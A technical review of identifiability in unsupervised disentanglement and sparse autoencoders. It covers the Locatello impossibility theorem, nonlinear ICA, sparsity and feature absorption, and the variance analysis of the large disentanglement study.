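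More images do not help, because they only improve the estimate of $P(\mathbf{x})$, which is the same whether the factors are $\mathbf{z}$ or $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$. In their 2020 commentary, Locatello and colleagues contrast this with learning from labelled examples, where even a simple method like copying the labels of the nearest neighbours approaches the right answer as the data grows without limit. Knowing the exact distribution of the factors would not help either, since $f$ preserves it. A penalty on dependence between latents cannot distinguish $\mathbf{z}$ from $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$, because both have a total correlation of zero.

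Preferring the simpler program seems a fair way to rule out the second one when positions are uniform, but it doesn't work for a variational autoencoder, whose prior is a standard normal distribution. There, $f$ is just multiplication by the matrix $A$. If the decoder begins by multiplying the code by a matrix of weights, as most do, changing those weights can absorb $A$ completely. The new decoder has the same size and shape as the old one and generates the same images with the same probabilities. Choosing between them therefore requires something other than a general preference for small or simple decoders, such as the independent noise that the encoder adds to each latent.

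### The older result on independent components

The problem is much older than disentanglement benchmarks. Factor analysis, a classical statistical method, models observations as linear mixtures of independent normal factors. Any rotation of the factors gives the same data, and statisticians have known about this "factor rotation" for decades.

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem for linear mixtures by assuming that the factors are independent and that at most one is normally distributed. The data then determines the factors up to order and scale. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to normal than the variables themselves, so ICA can recover the factors by finding the combinations of the observations that are furthest from normal. Synthetic activations for testing sparse autoencoders are also linear mixtures, but they contain more features than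 dimensions, which basic ICA does not allow.

With nonlinear mixtures this solution breaks down. Darmois gave the essential construction in 1952. Take any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, which may depend on each other in any way. Among all the observations with the same $x_1$, rank them by $x_2$ and record each one's percentile:

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

Percentiles are spread evenly within every such group, so the percentile is independent of $x_1$. Together, the two still determine $x_2$. With more variables, we repeat the step for each variable in turn. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) concludes that finding independent components and finding the true sources are the same task for linear mixtures but different tasks for nonlinear ones.

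The construction allows almost anything to count as a factor. We can choose the brightness of a single pixel as $x_1$ and declare it an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls an absurd case. We could also start from any smooth combination of the observed variables. Assuming that the true factors are not normal no longer helps, because the components in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* are uniform by construction, and we can rescale each one to have any distribution.

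Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that without limits on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions. Later papers usually cite their 1999 journal article. According to Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, that article contains two constructions: Darmois's, and one that uses maps that mix the coordinates of the factors but preserve their distribution. The $f$ of Theorem 1 is a map of this second kind.

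The 2019 theorem is a modest mathematical step. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a "slight variation" on Darmois. Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 article and claim as new only an explicit construction in which every coordinate of one set of factors depends on every coordinate of the other. That matches the informal definition of disentanglement, so the theorem applies directly to what the image methods were trying to do. The theorem also allows any random process $P(\mathbf{x}|\mathbf{z})$ between factors and image, including the noisy backgrounds of Noisy-dSprites, whereas the standard nonlinear ICA model assumes an invertible mixing function without noise.

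### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers only independent factors. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors but do not prove it. One possible approach is to use Darmois's construction to turn the dependent variables into independent ones, which the same reflection could then mix. A proof would still have to show that every factor affects every coordinate.

The factors must also have a density, which only continuous quantities do. This strictly excludes dSprites, where shape has three values and horizontal position has 32, but a cruder form of the ambiguity remains. Because dSprites contains every combination of factor values exactly once, we could reassign its 737,280 images to the combinations in any order and still have five independent factors that generate the same dataset. A smaller example shows that the alternative factors can be simple. Suppose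 a dataset has four equally common images: a blue square, a blue circle, a yellow square and a yellow circle. We could keep colour as one factor but replace shape with a factor that separates the blue square and the yellow circle from the other two images. These factors are also independent, but repainting a square now changes both.

The theorem's more important limit is that it rules out only a method that works whatever process made the images. Locatello and colleagues say the task may still be possible in practice, because real processes may have structure that a method can exploit through an inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything in the method or the data that favours one solution over others that fit equally well.

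*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* concludes that disentanglement without labels requires a bias in both the method and the data. Suppose two drawing programs use different factors but produce identical images. A method run with the same seed on each set of images would return the same code both times, and that code can be right for at most one of the programs. A bias built into the method leads it to a particular kind of solution, but the solution is correct only if the images came from the kind of process the method favours. Success on dSprites is therefore evidence that a method suits those images, but it does not show how well the method would do on images from another process.

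The theorem exposed a gap in the case for several disentanglement methods, even though its mathematics is unsurprising. Locatello and colleagues introduce the result with the words "perhaps unsurprisingly", and Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, had already called it well known that nonlinear ICA has many solutions. Zhang and Chan proposed choosing the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear, which is an explicit inductive bias that others can test or reject. FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and the two versions of DIP-VAE instead penalise dependence or correlation between latents, and $\mathbf{z}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ satisfy such penalties equally well. So when these methods did find the true factors, the penalty alone cannot have been the reason.

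The other common objection is that real data is structured, so a theorem about arbitrary processes has no bearing on it. The 2020 commentary concedes that the theorem ignores such structure. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) offers an assumption under which disentanglement is possible in theory. Each factor must be able to vary separately from the others, like a slider, and the paper acknowledges that observed data may not meet this condition. Temperature and altitude, for instance, may not occur in every combination, even where the missing combinations are physically possible. Data that covers every combination would still not be enough by itself, because the factors $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ of the second drawing program also occur in every combination. A proof of identifiability also has to restrict how the factors produce the image.

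Only some restrictions on the mixing function make the factors identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable, under mild conditions, if the function preserves angles locally, but not if it only preserves volumes. Anyone who appeals to the structure of real images therefore has to name the structure and show that it excludes the alternative factors.

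## Assumptions that make factors or features recoverable

The alternative factors $f(\mathbf{z})$ from the impossibility theorem fit the data as well as the true ones only if the data consists of single images with no further information. An added assumption can rule them out by providing more data, such as a label or a second image, that they fail to fit. It can also restrict the drawing process to exclude the one that the alternative factors would need.

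### A label, a video or a pair of images

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, assume that each image comes with another observed variable $\mathbf{u}$. This could be a class label, the time of recording or an earlier image. The factors have to be independent for each fixed value of $\mathbf{u}$,

$$p(\mathbf{z}|\mathbf{u}) = \prod_i p(z_i|\mathbf{u}),$$

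and their distributions have to change with $\mathbf{u}$. Any rival set of factors must then be independent within every class, which is much harder than being independent over the whole dataset.

Suppose there are two equally common classes of images and two normal factors with mean zero. In one class, $z_1$ has variance 1 and $z_2$ has variance 4, and in the other class the variances are swapped. If we rotate the axes of the code by 45 degrees, the two latents have a correlation of −0.6 in the first class and +0.6 in the second. These correlations cancel in the pooled data, so the rotation would not change a covariance penalty computed on unlabelled images. With labels, the rotation is easy to detect from the correlation within each class.

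The label does not help if the classes differ only in their means, because a normal distribution with equal variances still has independent coordinates after rotation, wherever its centre is. The general result of Khemakhem and colleagues therefore recovers the factors only up to an invertible matrix and a separate transformation of each factor. The matrix reduces to a reordering if, roughly speaking, $\mathbf{u}$ changes more than the means. With the extra variable, the drawing process can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as different factor values produce different images.

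Not every label is useful as $\mathbf{u}$. In dSprites, size, orientation and position have the same distribution for squares, ellipses and hearts, so using shape as $\mathbf{u}$ does not help separate the other factors.

Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, take the extra information from video. Between two frames, most factors hardly change and a few occasionally jump. They model the change in each factor with

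$$p(z_{t,i}|z_{t-1,i}) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i}-z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\right), \qquad \alpha < 2.$$

To see why α matters, suppose the heart moves one unit to the right. In the true code one latent changes by 1, and in a code rotated by 45 degrees two latents each change by 0.71. With α = 1, the changes add up to 1 in the true code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so the movement is less probable under the rotated code. With α = 2 (the normal distribution), we add the squares and get 1 for both codes, so the movement is equally probable under each and we can't detect the rotation.

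Klindt and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if it exactly reproduces the distribution of frame pairs. The proof assumes that the factors are standard normal in any single frame, that they change independently, that different factor values give different images, and that the model uses the correct α and λ.

Klindt and colleagues also checked whether real objects move like this, using more than 300,000 changes in position and size from natural videos. An α of about 0.5 fitted best, so the changes are sparse. But a movement often changes both the position and the apparent size of an object, which conflicts with the assumption of independent changes. They acknowledge that several of their premises don't hold in practice, so the theorem gives reason to expect improvement from video but doesn't guarantee it for any particular dataset.

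*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello and others, 2020) uses a third kind of extra information, pairs of images that share some of their factors. According to Klindt and colleagues, the proof of identifiability relies on this sharing. For example, if the heart is at the same height in both images but at different horizontal positions, only one latent changes in the true code, whereas both latents change under the map $f$ from the impossibility theorem. The pair therefore distinguishes the two codes, which a single image can't do.

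Comparing pairs of images cannot separate factors that always change together. If every pair that differs in size also differs in orientation, a code that mixes the two factors fits the pairs just as well as one that represents them separately. Suitable pairs are also much harder to find among ordinary photographs than in dSprites. Klindt and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that we know how many factors changed between two images.

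### Restricting how factors become images

Khemakhem and colleagues note that one can also restrict the drawing process, for instance by requiring it to be linear. In *When Is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) use the weaker restriction that the process preserves small distances, and they also assume that the factors are not normally distributed.

If equal small steps in the factors always produce equal small steps in the image, then the distances between neighbouring images give the distances between factor values. This determines the factors except for a shift, rotation or reflection of the axes. Independent component analysis can solve the remaining linear problem because the factors are assumed not to be normally distributed.

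The distance assumption is a strong one for images. In dSprites, turning a large heart by a few degrees changes more pixels than turning a small heart by the same angle, so equal changes in orientation do not produce equal changes in the image. A proof that assumes preserved distances therefore does not cover the full set of dSprites factors.

### Why sparsity breaks the symmetry

Synthetic activations meet one of the strictest restrictions on the generating process: each is a weighted sum of the active features. The 2019 theorem does not transfer directly to this case, because its map $f$ is generally nonlinear, and a process that first applies a nonlinear map to its factors no longer produces weighted sums of them. If the factors are normally distributed, $f$ is a matrix and the weighted sums are preserved, but sparse features are not normally distributed.

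If two features have perpendicular directions and independent standard normal strengths, the activations form a round cloud in which no direction stands out. If each feature is instead active on only 10% of inputs, independently of the other, then 81% of the activations are zero, 18% lie on one of two lines, and 1% lie elsewhere. The two lines are the feature directions, and they are easy to see.

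A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but it needs both latents for each of the 19% of activations that are not zero. Its L0, the average number of active latents, is 0.38, compared with 0.2 for the planted directions. Here, choosing the dictionary with the lowest L0 recovers the planted directions.

With more features than dimensions there is another complication, because the code may be ambiguous even if we know the directions. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, recall a classical condition that excludes such ambiguity, the restricted isometry property. In the form that gives uniqueness for codes with at most $k$ active latents, it requires some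 δ < 1 such that

$$(1-\delta)\|\mathbf{v}\|^2 \leq \|D\mathbf{v}\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$$

for every vector $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions. The proof is short. If two codes with at most $k$ active latents give the same activation, their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries and $D$ sends it to zero. The inequality on the left then forces the difference itself to be zero.

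The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition for $k = 1$, with δ = 0.5, but fail it for $k = 2$. So we can always identify a single active feature, but not necessarily two. The condition applies when we already know the dictionary, no input has more than $k$ active features, and the reconstruction is exact. Checking it on a large dictionary is infeasible because there are too many combinations of directions.

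If the dictionary is unknown, a proof also needs assumptions about how the features occur. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) report in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that earlier uniqueness results typically assume that the features' strengths or directions follow specific random models and that the number of features is known. Many real concepts imply one another, so they can easily violate assumptions about how features occur.

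### When sparsity prefers the wrong features

Suppose an experimenter plants two features with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{a}$ for "animal" and $\mathbf{d}$ for "dog", each with a fixed strength of 1. "Animal" is active on 30% of inputs. "Dog" is active on 10%, always together with "animal", because every dog is an animal. There are then only three kinds of activation:

| Input | Share of inputs | Activation | Planted features active | Alternative features active |
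|---|---|---|---|---|
| no animal | 70% | $\mathbf{0}$ | none | none |
| animal, not a dog | 20% | $\mathbf{a}$ | "animal" | "animal but not dog" |
| dog | 10% | $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$ | "animal", "dog" | "animal plus dog" |

The planted features have an L0 of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The alternative pair, with directions $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, reconstructs every activation just as well and has an L0 of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so a method that minimises L0 will select the alternative. A penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes also favours the alternative, because with dictionary directions of length 1 the sum averages 0.4 for the planted pair and about 0.34 for the alternative.

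In feature absorption, the "animal" latent does not activate on dogs because the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction. Someone inspecting the animal latent would find that it seems to represent animals but misses a third of them for no obvious reason. A standard encoder can easily compute this code by measuring the activation along $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d}$ for the animal latent, which gives 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs, and along $\mathbf{d}$ for the dog latent.

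A score that compares only directions would partly hide the problem. One learned direction matches "animal" perfectly and the other has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "dog", so the mean correlation coefficient is 0.85.

The fixed strengths make the example clearer, but the sparsity penalty can also favour absorption when the strengths vary. For example, if a dog input is $1.5\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{d}$, the alternative dictionary can write it as $0.5\,\mathbf{a} + (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})$. This uses two latents, so the alternative dictionary loses its L0 advantage, but the sum of the latents' sizes is still lower, at 1.91 instead of 2.5.

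The more important condition is that "dog" never occurs without "animal". If it did, the alternative pair would have to represent $\mathbf{d}$ as $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}) - \mathbf{a}$, which non-negative latents cannot do. But a spare latent could avoid this problem. Even for two independent features, each active on 10% of inputs at a fixed strength, adding a third latent for "both" lowers L0 from 0.2 to 0.19.

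The example is also ambiguous in the same way as the two drawing programs, because a generator that chooses between "animal but not dog" and "animal plus dog" would produce the same activations with the same probabilities. Restricting the process to sparse sums therefore rules out the construction in the 2019 theorem but leaves some rival explanations possible.

### What proofs about sparse autoencoders cover

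Chen and colleagues too model the data as weighted sums of feature directions, with strengths that cannot be negative. They assume that the number of active features per input stays bounded as the number of features $n$ grows, that active features are strong enough on average, and that different directions are nearly perpendicular. They also assume that features rarely occur together, which excludes the animal and dog case. Specifically, over all pairs of different features $i$ and $j$, the largest share of inputs containing $i$ that also contain $j$ must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

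Under these conditions, any two descriptions of the same data approximately agree, up to order, scale and the splitting of a feature into several narrower ones. The animal and dog example exceeds the limit on the share of one feature's inputs that also contain another, because 100% of inputs with "dog" also contain "animal". The limit also excludes many unrelated features. A feature active on 30% of inputs will appear in about 30% of the inputs of any independent feature, but the limit of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is only about 6% for 256 features. When Chen and colleagues tested 256 features in 48 dimensions, recovery fell sharply as the largest share approached this limit. The condition therefore seems to matter for their algorithm as well as the proof.

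Their algorithm adjusts the bias of each latent so that it is active on a chosen share of inputs. A simplified version keeps the biases fixed and scales the output down so far that each latent learns independently of the rest. For this version, they prove that after a constant number of steps, every planted feature has at least one latent pointing in almost the same direction. The proof assumes that the planted directions are random and that no feature is much rarer or weaker than the others.

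This simplification makes the required dictionary very large. One of Chen and colleagues' experiments used 1,024 latents and 384 planted features, with three active per input. Taken literally, the formula in the proof requires more than a million latents. Chen and colleagues explain that in ordinary training, a latent that has learned a feature makes the others less likely to learn it, which the proof does not take into account. The theorem guarantees that the planted directions are somewhere in the dictionary, but it does not cover the remaining latents, so a user who does not know the planted directions would still have to find out which latents to trust.

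Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that sparse autoencoders generally fail to fully recover the planted features unless these are so sparse that almost no input contains more than one. The sparse autoencoder they study uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, with no bias or sparsity penalty, and their features are active independently of one another.

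In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so they mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder whose dictionary exactly matches the planted directions still computes the wrong code, with latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, looks weaker than the first, and the third disappears. If only one feature is active, nothing cancels and the code is correct.

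The example is sound, but the general theorem behind it is false. Cui and colleagues claim that the planted directions minimise reconstruction error whenever they form opposite pairs or regular polygons and there are at least as many latents as features. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are a counterexample. With four latents, a dictionary that points up, down, left and right reconstructs every activation perfectly, whereas the planted directions turn (0.17, 0.30), an activation from another of the paper's examples, into (0, 0.30). Reconstruction error alone can therefore favour directions that have nothing to do with the features, which in one respect makes the case for recovery worse.

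In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, saw a similar problem in a test with planted features. When the sparsity penalty was too low, their method reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly. It recovered them well across a fairly broad range of higher penalties.

The result for very sparse features also has a narrow scope because, in its basic form, it requires every pair of planted directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. At most 1,536 directions can satisfy this in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the 16,384 planted features in SynthSAEBench. Cui and colleagues note that other activation functions can tolerate smaller angles. A bias can also suppress weak interference between features, so the need for such extreme sparsity may partly result from their simplified encoder.

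Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different dictionaries, which Nelson and colleagues compare to the disentanglement result that different codes can explain the same images equally well. Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, they define identifiability as agreement between training runs. With unlimited data, two runs should give nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign.

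They prove that this happens under four conditions. Both autoencoders must reconstruct the data closely, and their dictionaries must satisfy an approximate restricted isometry property, which applies only to combinations of latents that occur in the data. The combinations must also be varied enough that no two latents always occur together, and the strengths within each combination must vary. (While checking the proof with Lean, a proof-checking program, the researchers found that their original version of the last condition was too weak and replaced it.)

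Two runs can agree and both be wrong, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. In the animal and dog example, the planted pair violates the requirement on combinations, because any two inputs that share "dog" also share "animal". The absorbed pair satisfies it, because its two latents are never active together and each can occur alone. If the strengths also varied enough to meet the last condition, then under the theorem, runs could consistently agree on the wrong features. Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one run missed the planted features.

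### A unique answer that training may still miss

Identifiability is a property of the data and the assumed model, so proving it does not show that training will recover the factors. No real training run meets all four conditions that *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as requirements of the theory for the autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues: an infinitely flexible model, an encoder that can represent the exact distribution of codes, infinite data, and training that reaches the best possible value of the objective.

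A sparse autoencoder can fail at several stages. The data may not determine the dictionary, the dictionary may not determine the code, or a simple encoder may be unable to compute the code. Nelson and colleagues separated some of these stages on synthetic data with 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions. They trained autoencoders whose latents could be negative, as the planted strengths were, and compared runs with different seeds. The dictionaries were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but the sets of latents active on the same input had an overlap of only 0.487, where 1 means identical sets.

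Nelson and colleagues then kept the dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm, which raised the overlap to 0.914. The dictionaries were therefore mostly adequate, and the encoders were the weak point. Training from the start with an encoder that refines its code in five steps raised the overlap to 0.997.

On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same change improved reconstruction compared with a standard sparse autoencoder, but agreement between dictionaries fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.797. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, and add that the dictionaries may also be too small. Real features may also violate the conditions of the proof, for example because some always occur together. If the activations do not determine the features, neither better training nor a larger dictionary would help.

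## The study of 12,000 models: how much method, setting and seed mattered

The impossibility theorem rules out a method that works for every process that could have made the images, but existing methods might still do well on dSprites, Cars3D and the other benchmark datasets if the structure of those images happens to suit them. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training a model for every combination of 6 objective functions, 6 regularisation strengths, 50 seeds and 7 datasets.

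That makes 12,600 runs, which the paper reports as "more than 12,000". *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019), a Google blog post announcing the study, gives both "more than 12,000" and 12,800. Repeating the study would take one graphics processor about two and a half years, so the researchers released more than 10,000 of the trained models.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

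Two runs that differ only in the seed have the same objective, strength and images, but start from different random weights. The strengths were these:

| Objective | Quantity varied | Values |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | final information target $C$ | 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
| FactorVAE | weight on total correlation | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | weight on total correlation | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
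| DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II | weight on covariances | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

Since β-VAE with β = 1 is the ordinary VAE, the comparison includes a baseline without any extra pressure.

All methods otherwise used the same convolutional architecture (a standard type of image network), optimiser and learning rate, with ten latents, batches of 64 images and 300,000 training steps. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance and did not add more strengths after seeing the results, because that would have favoured whichever methods they tuned most.

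### How the variance divides

For each dataset and metric, the study has 1,800 scores. We can try to predict each score from the objective alone, which amounts to guessing the average score of all 300 runs with that objective. If $s_n$ is the score of run $n$, $\hat{s}_n$ the guess and $\bar{s}$ the average of all 1,800 scores, the share of variance explained is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (s_n - \hat{s}_n)^2}{\sum_n (s_n - \bar{s})^2}$$

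Averaged over datasets and metrics, the objective explains 37% of the variance in models' scores. Locatello and colleagues also predicted each model's score from the average of the 50 runs with the same objective and regularization strength, which explains 59% of the variance.

By subtraction, strength adds 22 percentage points, and the remaining 41% is variation between runs that differ only in their seed. The 22 points include any differences in how strength acts from one method to the next. Strength cannot be separated from method entirely, because a weight of 10 means something different in FactorVAE and in DIP-VAE. Chance does not distort these figures much, since 36 group averages would explain only about 2% of the variance in 1,800 random scores.

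Suppose the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.10 and their variance divides in these average proportions. The average scores of the six methods would then have a standard deviation of about 0.061, and the scores of runs that differ only in seed would have a standard deviation of about 0.064. Changing the seed would therefore move the score about as much as changing the method. Changing the strength within a method would move it less, with a standard deviation of about 0.047.

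The study's best-known conclusion is that random seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of model. Together they do, accounting for 63% of the variance, compared with 37% for the objective. But the hyperparameter alone adds less than the objective explains, and the seed alone explains only slightly more than the objective. In a figure caption in the 2019 study, Locatello and colleagues made the stronger claim that hyperparameters matter more than the model choice. They changed this to "hyperparameters and random seed" in the longer 2020 version.

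### Differences between datasets and metrics

The averages hide large differences. The next table averages the published figures over the six metrics for each dataset, with rounding to whole percentages:

| Image set | Objective | Added by strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
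| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| Average | 37% | 22% | 41% |

The choice of objective matters far more than anything else on SmallNORB, while the seed matters far more than anything else on Noisy-dSprites. Regularization strength outweighs the objective only on Shapes3D. One method that fails badly can make the objective matter a lot, even when the methods don't form a clear ranking. This may have happened on Scream-dSprites, where AnnealedVAE performed poorly.

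dSprites, the standard benchmark, is close to the overall average. But even on this one dataset, the answer depends on the metric:

| Metric on dSprites | Objective | Added by strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| FactorVAE | 47% | 7% | 46% |
| MIG | 26% | 46% | 28% |
| Modularity | 29% | 10% | 61% |
| DCI Disentanglement | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| SAP | 31% | 25% | 44% |

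On dSprites, regularization strength appears to matter most when models are scored with MIG, while the random seed appears to matter most with Modularity. With DCI Disentanglement, the seed matters less than either the method or the regularization strength.

The plots in the main text of the 2019 study make the seed look more important than these figures do. They show the distribution of FactorVAE scores on Cars3D for each method, then for each strength of FactorVAE. The distributions overlap heavily, and a good run with a bad strength often beats a bad run with a good strength. The seed accounts for 58% of the variance for that metric and dataset, compared with 41% on average. The plots are accurate, but a plot of MIG on SmallNORB, where the seed accounts for 12%, would have made the seed look less important.

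In another respect, the 37% overstates how much the objective matters to someone choosing a method. The analysis treats each dataset separately, so a method could come first on one dataset and last on another, and the objective would still explain a large share on both. Locatello and colleagues found that no method was consistently better than the others. Some reached higher maximum scores on particular datasets and metrics, but that does not tell us which method to use on new images.

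The 2020 version adds an eighth dataset, with photographs of a robot arm, and a seventh metric, the Interventional Robustness Score, which measures how far a latent moves when factors other than its own change. The text repeats the earlier figures of 37% and 59%, although the averages in its larger table are 43% and 64%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the new metric, for which the objective explains about 70% of the variance. Without that metric, the averages are 38% and 60%, so the original division barely changes.

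### Independent codes with correlated means

One possible reason the objective does not matter more, even though the methods differ in what they penalise, is that the penalties fail to make the latents independent. Locatello and colleagues checked this by fitting a multivariate normal distribution to the codes from 10,000 images per model and computing its total correlation. For two latents with correlation ρ, the total correlation is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$.

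The study measured total correlation twice, once for the noisy codes that the decoder receives in training and once for the means that researchers keep afterwards. The penalties mostly worked on the noisy codes, where total correlation was generally low and, in β-VAE and β-TCVAE, fell as the penalty strength increased. For the means, total correlation was often much higher, and in the same two methods it rose with the penalty strength. FactorVAE showed a weaker form of the same effect.

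The noise can hide a strong correlation. Suppose two latents carry little information, so that their means have a variance of 0.01 across images and the noise adds 0.99. If the means have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance is 0.009. Independent noise leaves the covariance unchanged but raises each variance to 1, so the noisy latents have a correlation of only 0.009, which leaves almost nothing for a penalty on the noisy codes to correct. This could also explain why a stronger penalty makes the problem worse, since it pushes more latents towards pure noise.

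DIP-VAE-I is the exception, because its penalty acts directly on the means. For DIP-VAE-II, whose penalty acts on the noisy codes, the means were uncorrelated on Shapes3D and Cars3D but not on dSprites. Like covariance, the test detects only linear dependence, so the researchers also measured the mutual information between latents. Most methods showed the same pattern, but in DIP-VAE-I the mutual information increased with the strength of the penalty.

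Five of the six objectives control a property of the noisy code, but every disentanglement score in the study is computed from the means. An objective can therefore work as designed and still leave the means correlated.

### Choosing a good run without labels

We could deal with a large spread between seeds by training fifty models and keeping the best, but only if we could recognise the good runs. We can't use the disentanglement metrics to pick them out when the factors are unknown, as they are in any real application. Locatello and colleagues argue that showing that one setting and one seed reach a high score is also not enough, because this proves that a good model exists without helping anyone find it.

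The researchers first compared median scores over the 50 seeds to look for a rule of thumb, such as a method or regularization strength that does well everywhere, but found none. Even with such a rule for choosing a setting, a user would still not know which of the runs with that setting to keep.

Next they tried ranking individual runs by quantities that need no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective of the ordinary VAE and the total correlation of the code. The correlations between these rankings and the disentanglement scores showed no clear pattern across metrics and datasets. For the reconstruction error, this agrees with the theorem, since a decoder can reconstruct the images equally well from an entangled code.

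The last approach was to find a good setting on a dataset with labels and use it on another. The trials that tested how well a setting transfers between metrics also covered changes of dataset. In each of 10,000 trials, the setting with the highest score on one seed competed with a randomly chosen model, and the percentages show how often it did at least as well:

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
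|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance alone would give about 50%, so changing the dataset removes most of the advantage, and changing both the dataset and the metric removes nearly all of it. The larger study of 2020 found almost the same numbers, with 52.7% for the hardest case. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, but the two datasets contain the same shapes in the same positions.

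The variance shares explain why even the easiest case stays well below 100%. If scores followed a normal distribution with the average shares, choosing the best of 36 settings on one seed would beat a random model in about 83% of trials, close to the observed 80.7%. Knowing for certain which setting is best would raise this only to about 90%, because a good setting can still produce a bad model on some seeds. Good seeds also don't transfer between datasets, so a good model from seed 17 on dSprites is no reason to expect one from seed 17 on Cars3D.

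### Limits of the study

Locatello and colleagues list several limits. They used only images, most of them synthetic, with a small number of independent, evenly distributed factors. They tested one architecture and kept the number of latents, optimiser, batch size and reconstruction loss fixed. The variance shares depend on these choices. For instance, if they had also varied the architecture, it would have taken some share, and a narrower range of strengths would have reduced the 22 points and increased the seed's share.

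The common setup may also have put some methods at a disadvantage. The study used batches of 64 images for every method, while the original experiments used 400 for DIP-VAE and 2,048 for β-TCVAE. β-TCVAE's estimate of total correlation is biased by an amount that depends on batch size. Locatello and colleagues reply that the inventors of β-TCVAE had found little effect on its performance even with small batches, and that a fair comparison requires the same settings for every method. They also concede that particular methods might have done better with other regularisation strengths. The results therefore show how these methods perform without special tuning, which might improve some of them.

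The study implemented all six methods and all six metrics from scratch because few official versions were available. Some details differ from the original papers. For example, the study computed MIG on the means, while the paper that introduced MIG used the noisy codes.

All the methods are also variational autoencoders with an added penalty. A comparison of less similar methods could give the objective a larger share.

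### Selection by agreement between seeds

Duan, Matthey and colleagues at DeepMind, including several inventors of β-VAE, gave the most direct answer to the selection problem. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), they proposed keeping the runs that agree with other runs. They assume that disentangled codes learned from the same images differ only in the order and sign of their latents, while entangled codes also differ in how they are entangled.

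Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) compares each model with others that have the same settings but different seeds. For every pair, it computes a table of similarities between one model's latents and the other's. Each informative latent contributes $r^2/\sum R$, where $r$ is its strongest similarity and $\sum R$ is the sum of all its similarities. The pair's score is the average of these contributions, and a model's score is the median over its pairs.

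For example, one code for the moving heart has one latent for each coordinate. If a second run learns the same two latents in the opposite order, each of its latents has a similarity of 1 with one latent in the first code and 0 with the other, so the pair of codes scores 1. If the second code's axes are instead turned by 45 degrees, each latent has a similarity of 0.71 with both latents in the first code and contributes 0.5/1.41, so the pair scores 0.35.

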